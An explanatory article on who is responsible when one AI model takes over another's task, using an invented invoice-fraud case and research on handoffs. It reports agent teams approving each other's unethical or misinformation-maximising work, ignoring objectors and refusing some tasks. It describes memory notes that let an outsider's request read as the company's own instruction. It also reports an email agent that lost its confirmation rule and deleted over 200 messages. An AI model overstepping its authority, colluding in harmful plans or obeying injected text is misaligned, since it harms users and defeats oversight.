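# Responsibility for errors when one AI model takes over another's task

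## How a task passes between models, and what it means to be responsible

Many AI products now use more than one model on a single task. A language model (an AI system trained to read and produce text) starts a task such as repairing a program or paying a bill, and partway through, the software around it switches to a different model. The second model took no part in the earlier work and continues from whatever text, notes or files the first one left. If the finished work contains a mistake, people have to find out where it entered and then decide who or what is responsible. That could include either model, the software that moved the work between them, the business that set up the arrangement and the company that built the models. The subject draws on engineering, which can trace the mistake, and on moral philosophy and law, which have long dealt with harms that many people in an organisation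 helped to cause.

### The parts of a pipeline and who controls them

A *model* is a trained AI system with a particular version and particular weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the system responds. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, and each run on one stretch of a task is an *instance*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats every running instance as a distinct entity with its own context, meaning the text it has to work from. Two instances of the same model can give different answers because they received different text, but they share any flaw in the model itself.

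A model on its own only produces output. To edit a file or pay a bill, it needs software that turns the output into actions and feeds the results back. A *pipeline* combines several model runs, tools and checks to carry out one task. Its *orchestration layer* is the software that chooses which model acts next, what information that model gets and what it may do. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up the pipeline and uses it for their own purposes, and the *provider* is the company that develops a model and supplies it to others.

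The provider usually decides how to train the model, which safeguards come with it and when to retire it. The operator decides what the pipeline is for, which accounts and files it can reach, and where a person must approve. Control of the orchestration layer varies more. An operator may write it in-house, rent it from a specialist vendor, or get it from the provider along with the model, as users of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code do. So asking whether the orchestration layer is responsible for an error usually means asking whether whoever built or configured it is responsible.

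Control over model switches can also be split within one product. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a company that uses Claude Code can limit which models its staff may select, and can install a check that runs before a requested switch and can block it. Anthropic still decides which models are available in the first place.

### Why systems swap models during a task

A *handoff* is the point where one model stops and another continues the same task. The first model is the *sender* and the second is the *receiver*. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes such switches as routine in deployed systems.

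The most obvious reason to switch models is cost. Strong models are expensive to run, so a router, software that picks a model for each request, sends easy work to a cheaper one. Replit, which builds software from a user's description, has a router that can change models as the task changes. GitHub's Copilot coding assistant also chooses models by task difficulty and model availability, but according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, switching mid-session raised costs without improving quality enough. Copilot therefore routes at "natural cache boundaries", roughly the points where switching does not waste text the system has already processed and stored.

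Outages can also move a task between models. If the main model in Claude Code is overloaded or unavailable, the software can try up to three substitutes the user has listed, in order. The substitution lasts one turn, and the next message goes to the main model first, so a session can pass from one model to another and back within minutes.

A fallback can also follow a refusal. Several Claude models run with classifiers, which are automated checks that flag risky requests, most often about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps usually goes to a less capable model by default, while customers who call the models from their own software have to turn this on. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document from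 an outsider can trigger a change of model that nobody at the operator asked for.

Escalation moves a task the other way, from a weak model to a stronger one. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes an escalation feature in LiteLLM, which routes requests among different companies' models. With the sample settings, the router treats a task as stuck if the newest tool call has repeated or failed at least three times in the last six calls, and then moves the task up one tier. The router moves it back down when it no longer looks stuck. The operator has to turn the feature on.

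A task often passes to a cheaper model when the user reaches a usage limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026 ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking, at its medium setting, when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Other switches are planned, as in the Claude Code mode where an Opus model plans the work and a cheaper Sonnet model carries it out.

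Finally, providers replace old versions. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An upgrade can be less visible when a user selects a model in Claude Code by a short name such as "haiku", which points to different versions over time. A session saved on Haiku 4.5 may then reopen on Haiku 5.5. Specifying the full version name prevents this.

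A model can consult another model without handing over its task. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a feature that lets the working model send the whole conversation to a second, usually stronger model, get advice and then continue the task itself. Bad advice can still cause an error, but the same model takes each next step.

### What crosses a handoff

The receiver may get the full transcript, a summary, access to shared memory, or nothing except the files that the sender changed.

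A full transcript is the safest of these, but the receiving model may still lack the reasons for what the sender wrote. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a different model often cannot use it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer who changes models should keep sending the whole conversation, but the system silently drops any reasoning that the new model cannot read. More can go missing after a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that if a Claude model declines partway through streaming an answer, only the text of the partial answer passes to the substitute as context, without any tool call.

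Summaries save money and space. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long conversation approaches that limit, the orchestration layer may have a model summarise it. The receiving model will not know what the summary omits unless it can look elsewhere. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists information loss between agents among the ways such systems fail even when one organisation controls every part.

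*Shared memory* means stored notes, files or records that more than one model can read or write. It can preserve a detail that a summary loses, but the receiver has to open the right record to find it. If the receiver gets only the changed files, it can see the results but not the reasons for them. For example, it might find a new account number in a supplier's record and no sign that anyone had doubted it.

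Not every handoff loses information. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in several industries for their 2026 framework and found that tightly controlled customer-facing systems often have one active agent at a time and pass on the original context in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But even with the full context, results can shift simply because a different model wrote the earlier turns, as Khraishi and colleagues found.

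### The invoice example

The following case is invented.

1. A company uses a pipeline to pay its suppliers. An email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier, with an invoice for $40,000 and a request to pay into a new bank account. A fraudster sent it.
2. Model A processes the email and writes a note: "new bank details received, not yet confirmed".
3. The orchestration layer replaces model A with model B and gives B a summary. The summary keeps "new bank details received" and drops "not yet confirmed".
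4. Model B prepares a $40,000 payment to the new account.
5. Model C, which checks payments before they go out, approves it.
6. The money reaches the fraudster. The company, as operator, had set no rule requiring anyone to confirm new bank details.

Any of the usual reasons for a swap could explain step 3. It matters more who built the orchestration layer and whether model C had access to A's original note or only to the summary, but the example leaves both open.

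The fraudster is the obvious wrongdoer. But fraudsters tend to vanish, and the loss then falls on somebody else.

Model A could have asked a person to confirm the details, or put the doubt in a separate field ("confirmed: no") that a summary would be less likely to lose. But its note was accurate, and a receiver that got all of it would have had the fact it needed. The orchestration layer could have passed the note on unchanged. It could also have refused to release a payment while any detail in the record was unconfirmed.

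Model B had less information, but it could see that the bank details had changed shortly before a large payment, which is a familiar sign of invoice fraud. It could have searched for a confirmation or asked for one, if the operator had given it the means. Model C could have compared the new account number with the one the company had paid before. Reid and colleagues recommend extending to AI the old office rule that nobody should both initiate and approve an important action. The pipeline formally followed that rule, since B prepared the payment and C approved it. But if C worked only from the same summary, it was checking the payment against the text that had misled B, so its approval gave very little assurance.

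The operator could have prevented the error most simply, by requiring an employee to telephone the supplier, on a number already on file, before the pipeline paid any changed account. If the pipeline had enforced that rule, a bad summary would not have mattered. The providers were less directly involved. A, B and C may come from three different providers, none of which knew how the operator would combine them. But the providers could have trained their models to treat changed payment details with suspicion, or tested how the models behave when they continue from another model's summary and told customers the results.

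Several of these changes would have prevented the loss on their own, so each party can correctly say that the loss would not have happened if another had acted differently.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The question "who was responsible for the lost $40,000?" has at least five meanings.

- Who caused it? The omission of "not yet confirmed" was one cause of the payment, whether or not anyone was at fault.
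- Who is blameworthy? A manager who knew about this kind of fraud and kept putting off a confirmation rule may deserve blame, which normally requires some knowledge and control.
- Who owes an explanation? The company owes its auditors an account of how the payment got through two models and a check.
- Who is liable to pay? A contract or a court may place the loss on the operator or on the vendor of the orchestration layer, with or without moral blame.
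- Who has a duty to prevent it next time? Whoever now maintains the summarising step has to repair it, even if that person joined the company after the loss.

Writers on AI governance use more than one of these senses. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning *causal* responsibility for an outcome. In the same framework, they also want an identifiable party to be "answerable" for each agent, including its actions and the guardrails around it. This second sense is closest to owing an explanation.

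A party can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Model A was one of the causes of the payment, since the summary drew on its note, but nothing in the note is grounds for blame. An insurer may have to pay for a loss it did not cause. The operator may owe an explanation even if a vendor's faulty software dropped the words.

Arguments about AI errors go wrong when somebody establishes responsibility in one sense and then treats the others as settled. Suppose we know from the records that the warning disappeared in the summary. That is a finding about cause, but whether the vendor owes the company $40,000 depends on further facts, such as whether the vendor had warned that summaries lose detail and whether the company chose them anyway to save money. Somebody will bear the loss even if the error has no single cause. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from the interaction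 of several agents and have no single point of failure.

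## The problem of many hands and the excuse of being replaceable

Responsibility was hard to assign in government long before AI pipelines existed. A policy may pass through advisers, drafters, lawyers and a minister, and when it goes wrong each of them can blame the others. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

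### Thompson's two criteria

Thompson thought that individuals can still be responsible despite this problem. In his view, people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it (the causal criterion) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion).

The causal criterion is easy to meet. Someone counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. Thompson called this test "deliberately weak" in a 1987 book that Dobel (1988) reviewed in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*. Many people can pass it at once, and passing it does not make anyone the main cause. Thompson (2017) writes in *Designing Responsibility* that we usually identify the most important causes by asking who departed from what we expect of a person in that position. An oil executive who neglected a duty may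 be one of the most important causes of a spill, even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it. In the invoice example, model A's note and the operator's missing rule both caused the payment, but the missing rule stands out because we expect a company that pays suppliers to have one.

The volitional criterion comes in degrees. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive meets the criterion if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the exact one. So the company only had to know that summaries leave things out and that fraudsters send false bank details, without predicting that a summary would lose the words "not yet confirmed".

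Officials who plead compulsion say they had no choice, but they usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. They are still responsible for which option they took. If a provider retires a model at short notice, the operator cannot keep using it, but can test the replacement or stop payments for a day.

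Thompson rejected two simpler answers. One is hierarchical and holds the person at the top responsible for everything, including errors that person may have had no way to prevent. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, and that the search for who did what often stops there.

The other answer is collective and blames the organisation as a whole. That makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. It ignores distinctions that most people would want to keep, several of which Dobel takes from Thompson's book. For example, someone who fought a bad policy is less responsible than someone who pushed for it, and someone with more knowledge or power is more responsible than someone with less. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation, as long as the inquiry does not end with the fine.

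His example is the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" but did not name who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change. A company that writes "context was lost in the handoff" in its report on the $40,000 payment has the same problem.

Thompson (2004) argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* that someone who is more to blame does not necessarily have to pay a larger share of the compensation.

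The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The overdoses came from several faults in design, testing and management, and no one person's mistake explained them. Nissenbaum described three more obstacles to accountability: software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them, people treat bugs as inevitable, and people blame the computer, as they now do when they say "the model got it wrong."

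### When a group is responsible and none of its members is

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors use "the problem of many hands" more narrowly. In their definition, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual responsible. Thompson's problem can arise when several people are at fault and it is hard to tell which. Better records would help with that, but not with van de Poel's problem, because there is no guilty individual to find.

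Van de Poel and his co-authors set five conditions for blaming someone. The person must be capable of moral agency, roughly the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. They must also have helped cause the outcome, have known or been in a position to know what might happen, have been free to act differently, and have done something wrong. The table applies these conditions to the invoice example. For the models and the summariser, "knowledge" means only the information they received.

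| | Moral agency | Causation | Knowledge | Freedom | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Disputed | Yes, its note was the basis of the summary | Had the doubt in its context | Could have asked a person, if it had the means | No, the note was accurate |
| Summariser | Disputed at best | Yes, it dropped the warning | Had the whole note | Limited by its instructions | A fault, perhaps its builder's |
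| Model B | Disputed | Yes, it prepared the payment | Had the change of details, but not the doubt | Could have asked, if it had the means | Perhaps, since a sudden change is a sign of fraud |
| Model C | Disputed | Yes, it could have stopped the payment | Depends on whether it saw A's note | Could have refused approval | Perhaps |
| Operator | Yes, at least for the people who run it | Yes, a rule would have stopped the payment | Should have known about this kind of fraud | Yes | Yes, it neglected a basic precaution |

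If none of the models is a moral agent, the operator is the only party in the table that can be blameworthy, and it appears to meet every condition for blame. In that case, the invoice example is a problem of many hands in Thompson's sense but probably not in van de Poel's.

The case could still become a problem of many hands inside the company. Suppose the accounts department reasonably believed that the IT department had set up a confirmation rule, while IT reasonably believed that accounts was phoning suppliers. The company as a whole would have failed to take a basic precaution, but it would be hard to blame any one employee.

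Suppose instead that the company did require a person to confirm any bank details marked as unconfirmed. The vendor of the orchestration layer had tested that these marks survive a summary, and the providers knew of no problem. The mark disappears anyway. Each party took reasonable care, so no individual is to blame, and there may be no collective to blame either. Van de Poel and his co-authors count a group with no shared aim as a collective if one could reasonably expect its members to organise to prevent a harm. A vendor, an operator and three providers might be such a group. They could, for example, agree on a standard way to mark unconfirmed facts. If it is unreasonable to expect that of them, the loss is an accident for which no individual or group is to blame.

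### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

Someone who is easy to replace has a special excuse. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. If I had not done this, someone else would have.
2. So the outcome would have happened without me.
3. A person causes an outcome only if it would not have happened without that person's act.
4. So I did not cause the outcome.
5. Nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not cause.
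6. So I am not responsible.

Thompson notes that the excuse is more common in official life than in private life because its first premise is more often true there. If one clerk refuses to stamp a form, another will probably stamp it. The excuse moves responsibility to the substitutes, but each substitute could make the same excuse. If we accept it from one person, we have to accept it from all the others, and then nobody is responsible.

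Thompson therefore rejects the third premise. He instead uses a test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it would have been necessary for that outcome had no other act sufficient to produce it been present. Suppose two clerks can each release a payment. One does, and the other would have done it a minute later. Without the second clerk, the payment would have required the first clerk's act, so the first clerk caused it.

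This reply assumes that someone must be responsible, but sometimes nobody is. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation, describes a large group of people who pour paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source told them it was harmless. They pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that the solvent is toxic, adds a little more, which makes no difference. The paper concludes that indignation at Adam's recklessness is fitting, but indignation at him over the dead fish is not. Excusing Adam for the deaths does not mean excusing a crowd of guilty people, because the others were already innocent. Thompson's reply is therefore strong only if the substitutes would also have been at fault.

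Suppose the operator shows that if model B had not been running, model D would have taken its place and prepared the same payment. We could excuse B, then D, then every other model on the operator's list, but this would not excuse the operator, who drew up the list. So when the replaceable parts are models, Thompson's chain of excuses still leaves someone responsible.

The excuse is also less useful to an AI model than to an official. An official who says "someone else would have done it" is usually trying to distract from a choice, since officials can refuse, protest or resign. If models are not moral agents, they bear no blame that the excuse could help them avoid.

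The claim that B was replaceable is still useful evidence. If every available model would have prepared the payment from that summary, switching models would not prevent the next loss, and the operator should change the summary or add a rule. People can test the claim by running the same step many times with other models, which nobody can do with a minister's decision. If half of the alternatives stop and ask for confirmation, the choice of B made a difference. Usually the operator made that choice, but a provider's automatic fallback might have made it.

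The excuse is more serious when a company uses it to defend its own conduct. B's provider could argue that without B, the operator would have bought a rival's model with the same weakness, and the rival could say the same about B. Thompson's reply works well here because both companies employ people who could have tested for the weakness. The one exception is when B's provider knew about the weakness and its rivals had no way to know, which puts B's provider in Adam's position. It then deserves blame for selling the model without a warning but, on that view, perhaps not for the $40,000 loss.

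The excuse of being replaceable helps the operator less. Another business might have built an equally careless pipeline, but that pipeline would not have paid a fraudster from this company's account. Thompson recommends describing outcomes specifically because this makes it easier to find the people responsible. For example, "this company paid a new account without calling the supplier" has far fewer causes than "invoice fraud".

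### Whether responsibility can disappear

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility disappears as often as these examples suggest. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, say that such conclusions are "too quick" and come mainly from a mistake in method. They criticize Philip Pettit, among others, who argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is.

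In later work, however, Braham and van Hees (2018) found that avoiding such cases involves a trade-off. *Voids or Fragmentation* defines a *responsibility void* as a situation where people's interactions produce an outcome for which no one is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that, for a large class of situations, a decision procedure can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation or is dictatorial, meaning that one person's choice settles the result.

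Few companies want one person to settle every payment, so most will have to accept either voids or fragmentation. In the invoice example, responsibility looks fragmented. The vendor may be responsible for the lost warning, the operator for the missing rule, and model B's provider for weak training on fraud, but perhaps nobody is responsible for the whole payment. That is enough for a company that wants to know what to fix, but it won't satisfy someone who wants one party to answer for the loss.

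The best objection to applying this result to AI is that it concerns procedures in which people make the choices. In a pipeline, some steps are outputs that no person chose. We can treat those outputs as risks and hold whoever accepted the risks responsible. But if it was reasonable to accept a small risk and the harm happens anyway, there may be a responsibility void after all. Da Silva (2024) reports in *Responsibility Gaps* that some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or that they call for any response.

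Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI does not create a new kind of gap at all. The argument starts from control: AI seems to create a responsibility gap because no agent has the control that responsibility requires. What follows depends on what kind of agent an AI system is, and an earlier summary, Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, considers three possibilities:

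- The system is a moral agent and can be responsible. We then have to understand it as part of a familiar topic, responsible collective agency.
- The system is a moral agent but cannot be responsible. Responsibility then has to lie with the people around it, and we are back to the problem of many hands.
- The system is not a moral agent. The same conclusion follows.

Llorca Albareda accepts that AI gives people new things to answer for, such as huge training datasets and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

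The argument has trouble with the case of a programmer who builds, trains and runs a small model alone, and whose model causes a harm that nobody could have foreseen. The programmer lacked control even though no one else was involved, so the gap cannot come from the number of people. Llorca Albareda could answer that the models businesses use are never one person's work. That is true, but unpredictable behaviour and having many contributors are still separate difficulties, and a pipeline can have both.

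For the invoice example, though, the reduction is convincing. Omitting a warning from a summary is a foreseeable kind of mistake, and Thompson's criteria require no more foresight than that. We can assign responsibility by asking who should have expected the mistake and could have guarded against it, without a new theory of responsibility for AI.

### One model working as a team

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each assumes that someone else will, which social psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. An Anthropic study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), might look like evidence that AI models do the same. The researchers gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents. In the main comparison, every agent in a team ran the same model but had a different role.

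Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal, and they drew on real US enforcement cases. In one, a bank wants higher lending profits and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who extend their loans or pay late fees. The agents in the consulting teams emailed each other, and one of them wrote the proposal. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news stories from a dataset where false stories tended to get more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

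AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers scored the software by running it on new data.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned top ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without them, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

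Shen and colleagues mention diffusion of responsibility in a footnote, in connection with agents that approved each other's work too easily. In one run, an agent had written a fairly balanced way to rank news stories, but approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this approval, but the study did not test for it. A test would give an agent the same job and information each time, and vary only whether its instructions mention other agents that will check the result. In this study, adding agents also changed each agent's information and job.

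Most of the other behaviour in the transcripts has a simpler explanation. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news project, an agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Neither could see the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 stories, compared with 20% for a single agent. These failures are more like the lost "not yet confirmed" than a crowd of bystanders, although the agents worked side by side and none took over another's task.

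The gap also depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, since it scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Team size and structure had little effect across 90 versions of the consulting team.

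The single agents and the teams both ran Opus 4.1, so the gap between them must have come from how the teams worked. An operator who had tested only a single agent would have missed it. The provider could also have helped reduce the gap, since its newer model nearly removed it on most of the tasks.

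## What the next model inherits

Testing two models separately may not show how well one will continue the other's work. Text written by the first model can lead the second into mistakes it would not have made alone. In 2026, several research groups measured this effect by having one model finish what another had started. Others studied stored notes, which can mislead a model long after the one that wrote them has stopped working on the task.

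### The same model does better or worse after a different sender

Khraishi and colleagues paired nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, with one another in both orders, for 72 possible switches. The sender wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, which the receiver wrote. For comparison, each receiver handled the same conversations from start to finish.

The researchers took 200 conversations from each of two standard benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions depend on earlier answers. In Multi-IF, a user adds instructions over three turns, such as a required keyword or a length limit, and the last answer succeeds only if it follows all of them.

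On Multi-IF, the effect of the switch on the receiver's success rate ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The biggest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the early turns for GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in the test. On CoQA, scores moved by up to about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 switches, 18 had statistically significant effects on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, while chance alone would produce three or four on each. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

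The CoQA result is surprising because the receiver could see the full passage throughout. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that receivers sometimes treat the sender's earlier answers as settled and stay consistent with them instead of rechecking the passage. In the invoice example, model B might make the same kind of mistake even with the original email in its context.

To separate the sender's influence from the receiver's, the researchers used this formula:

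Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Δ(A→B) is the change in B's score when A writes the earlier turns instead of B. μ is the average change over all 72 switches. α_A measures how much better or worse receivers do after model A than after an average sender, and β_B measures how much better or worse model B handles other models' text than an average receiver. ε is what remains for that pair.

On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 42.9% of conversations on its own but in only 35.4% after taking over from GPT-5-nano, a loss of 7.6 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Fitting the formula to the published results gives μ = +2.0, α = −2.6 for GPT-5-nano and β = −4.0 for Haiku 4.5. These add up to a predicted loss of 4.6 points, so ε is −3.0.

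The 2.6 points of the loss attributed to GPT-5-nano and the 4.0 attributed to Haiku 4.5 are averages over the other models in the study, so a different set of models would change them. The last 3 points can't be attributed to either model alone, because this pair did worse than we would expect from each model's results with other partners. Some of that may be chance, since 3 points is only about 6 conversations out of 200. Across all the switches, the formula predicted 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The rest is a mixture of chance and effects specific to one pair, so investigating a failed handoff by testing each model separately can miss the cause.

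Whether the switch did harm depends on what the operator would have done without it. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 33.3% of conversations on its own. Compared with using Haiku 4.5 throughout, the switch lowered the success rate by 7.6 points, but compared with staying with GPT-5-nano, it raised the rate by about 2 points. The result of Thompson's test for a cause therefore depends on which alternative we compare the switch with.

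An operator can look for bad pairs of models in advance by replaying old conversations and letting the new model continue them, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend. The test should use the operator's own kind of task, because results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Models that were good at handing over on one benchmark tended to be good at it on the other (a correlation of about 0.6), but performance at taking over was much less consistent (about 0.2).

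### How much of the earlier work to pass on

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs longer than a single turn, using 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which automated tests check whether a repair works. The study paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one from the same company: Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

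The receiver always kept the files that the sender had edited. It also got either the full transcript, a summary by the sender, a summary it wrote itself, or only the original task and a short message saying that another agent had worked on it. The researchers tested handoffs in both directions and at seven switching points, and also ran each model alone, for a total of 58,000 runs.

They measured how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model each handoff recovered:

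recovered share = (handoff − weak model alone) ÷ (strong model alone − weak model alone)

Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% of the tasks, Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%, and Opus 4.7 with Haiku's full transcript solved 69.2%. Switching to Opus therefore closed 8.5 points of the 18.5-point gap between the two models, or 46%. The published figure is 47% because the researchers calculated the share at each switching point and then averaged the results.

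| What the receiver got besides the files | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No transcript or summary | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model did best when it saw none of the weak model's transcript. The receiver and the files were the same in each case, so the transcript caused the difference in results. With the Claude pair, discarding the weak model's work and starting again with Opus 4.7 would have solved 79.2% of the tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of the abandoned work, compared with 69.2% at $1.61 for continuing from the full transcript.

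Dropping the transcript did harm when a strong model handed over to a weak one. In the Claude pair, weak models that saw only the files took 1.6 times as many steps as those given the strong model's summary, and in the GPT pair they took twice as many, probably because they had to work out again what the strong model already knew.

In the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues also tested passing on Haiku's full transcript with a message that a different model had done the earlier work. The recovered share rose from 48% to 55%, still below the 64% for dropping the transcript. The gain in tasks solved was only 1.2 points, which could be chance. So telling the receiver about the switch may help a little, but it does not cancel the transcript's influence.

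Dropping the transcript does not suit every task. In coding, the receiver can still read the original problem and inspect the files. When the researchers used conversations in which the user revealed requirements one at a time, a strong Claude model with the full transcript recovered 86% of the gap. In web research, where the transcript holds the evidence found, the strong GPT model recovered 96%. A payment task is more like these two than like coding, because much of what matters is in earlier messages.

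*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between the two directions with other models and benchmarks. It also tested a compromise in which the history was saved in a log file that the receiver could search, instead of being loaded in full into the receiver's context. When a strong model took over from a small one, the log file gave better results in 10 of 12 comparisons, the same result in one and a worse result in one. For example, when Kimi K3 took over programming tasks three-quarters of the way through, it solved 50.4% of them with the log file and 37.2% with the history in its context. A pipeline can therefore give model B access to model A's exact words without making it read all of them.

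The timing of a switch can also cause an error. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6 Sol handed a data-analysis task to the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. When the handoff came 30% of the way through, Sol had not yet found that the horizontal axis needed converting, and Qwen analysed the data on the wrong scale. When the handoff came at 45%, after Sol had found the conversion, Qwen finished the task correctly. Sol could solve this task alone and Qwen could not, so the failure came from switching too early. Handoffs to a weaker model tended to succeed once there was a working draft, some feedback from running or inspecting it, and a narrow job left to do. The stronger models were unreliable at choosing when to hand over. On 113 tasks, Kimi K3 never handed over and GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

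KC and Budathoki's *Handoff Debt* (2026) seems to contradict the advice to drop a transcript. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and let one of three models continue. Models that received a transcript or notes needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than those that received only the files. With the full transcript, their success rate was also 6 to 15 percentage points higher.

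However, none of these receivers was stronger than the sender, judging by how many tasks they solved from the files alone, so the result agrees with what Ganz and colleagues found when a strong model handed over to a weak one. The instructions also differed. KC and Budathoki told receivers to treat the handoff text as historical evidence and check it against the files, while Ganz and colleagues passed on the full transcript without comment in their main test. Neither study shows how much that instruction helped.

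KC and Budathoki also tried notes with fixed fields, including one for what remained uncertain, which seems ideal for "not yet confirmed". These notes worked about as well as ordinary summaries, with differences of around 1 point in tasks solved. Programming may be a poor test of the idea, since a receiver that misses a doubt about some code can still run the code and see it fail, while Model B gets no such signal before it pays a fraudster.

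### Notes that lose their source

A model that reads a note in shared memory may not know who wrote it or what has happened since. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes two ways such memory can fail. A summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. An old summary can also override newer evidence because the search function ranks it higher.

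*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists two more problems: notes that nobody can trace to a source, and contradictory notes that stay in memory side by side. The researchers tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service developed by a company that employs some of them. They could trace all 50 of their test chains of notes back to the original writer.

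Contradictions were harder for MemClaw to handle. It has a detector that finds conflicting notes and marks the older one as outdated, but a filter for duplicates runs first. Contradictory notes often have nearly the same wording, and the filter rejected 206 of the 400 test notes, partly because the test texts were repetitive. The detector caught the conflict in all 90 pairs where both notes got past the filter. If the memory already contains "new bank details confirmed" and model A tries to add "new bank details not confirmed", a filter like this might discard the correction as a duplicate before it reaches the detector.

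A note can also gain authority that its source never had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this *authority collapse*. The same claim comes from two sources, only one of which has the right to make it, and after summarising nobody can tell the two apart. The fraudster's email asks the company to use a new account. If the memory records this as "pay this supplier into the new account", a later model could read it as an instruction from the company. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes the same danger within a single session, where compressing the context can change who a request appears to come from.

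### When a note turns into a permission

In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) describe a case from February 2026. An agent managing someone's email had an instruction to confirm before acting. It lost that instruction when the software compressed its context, and then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

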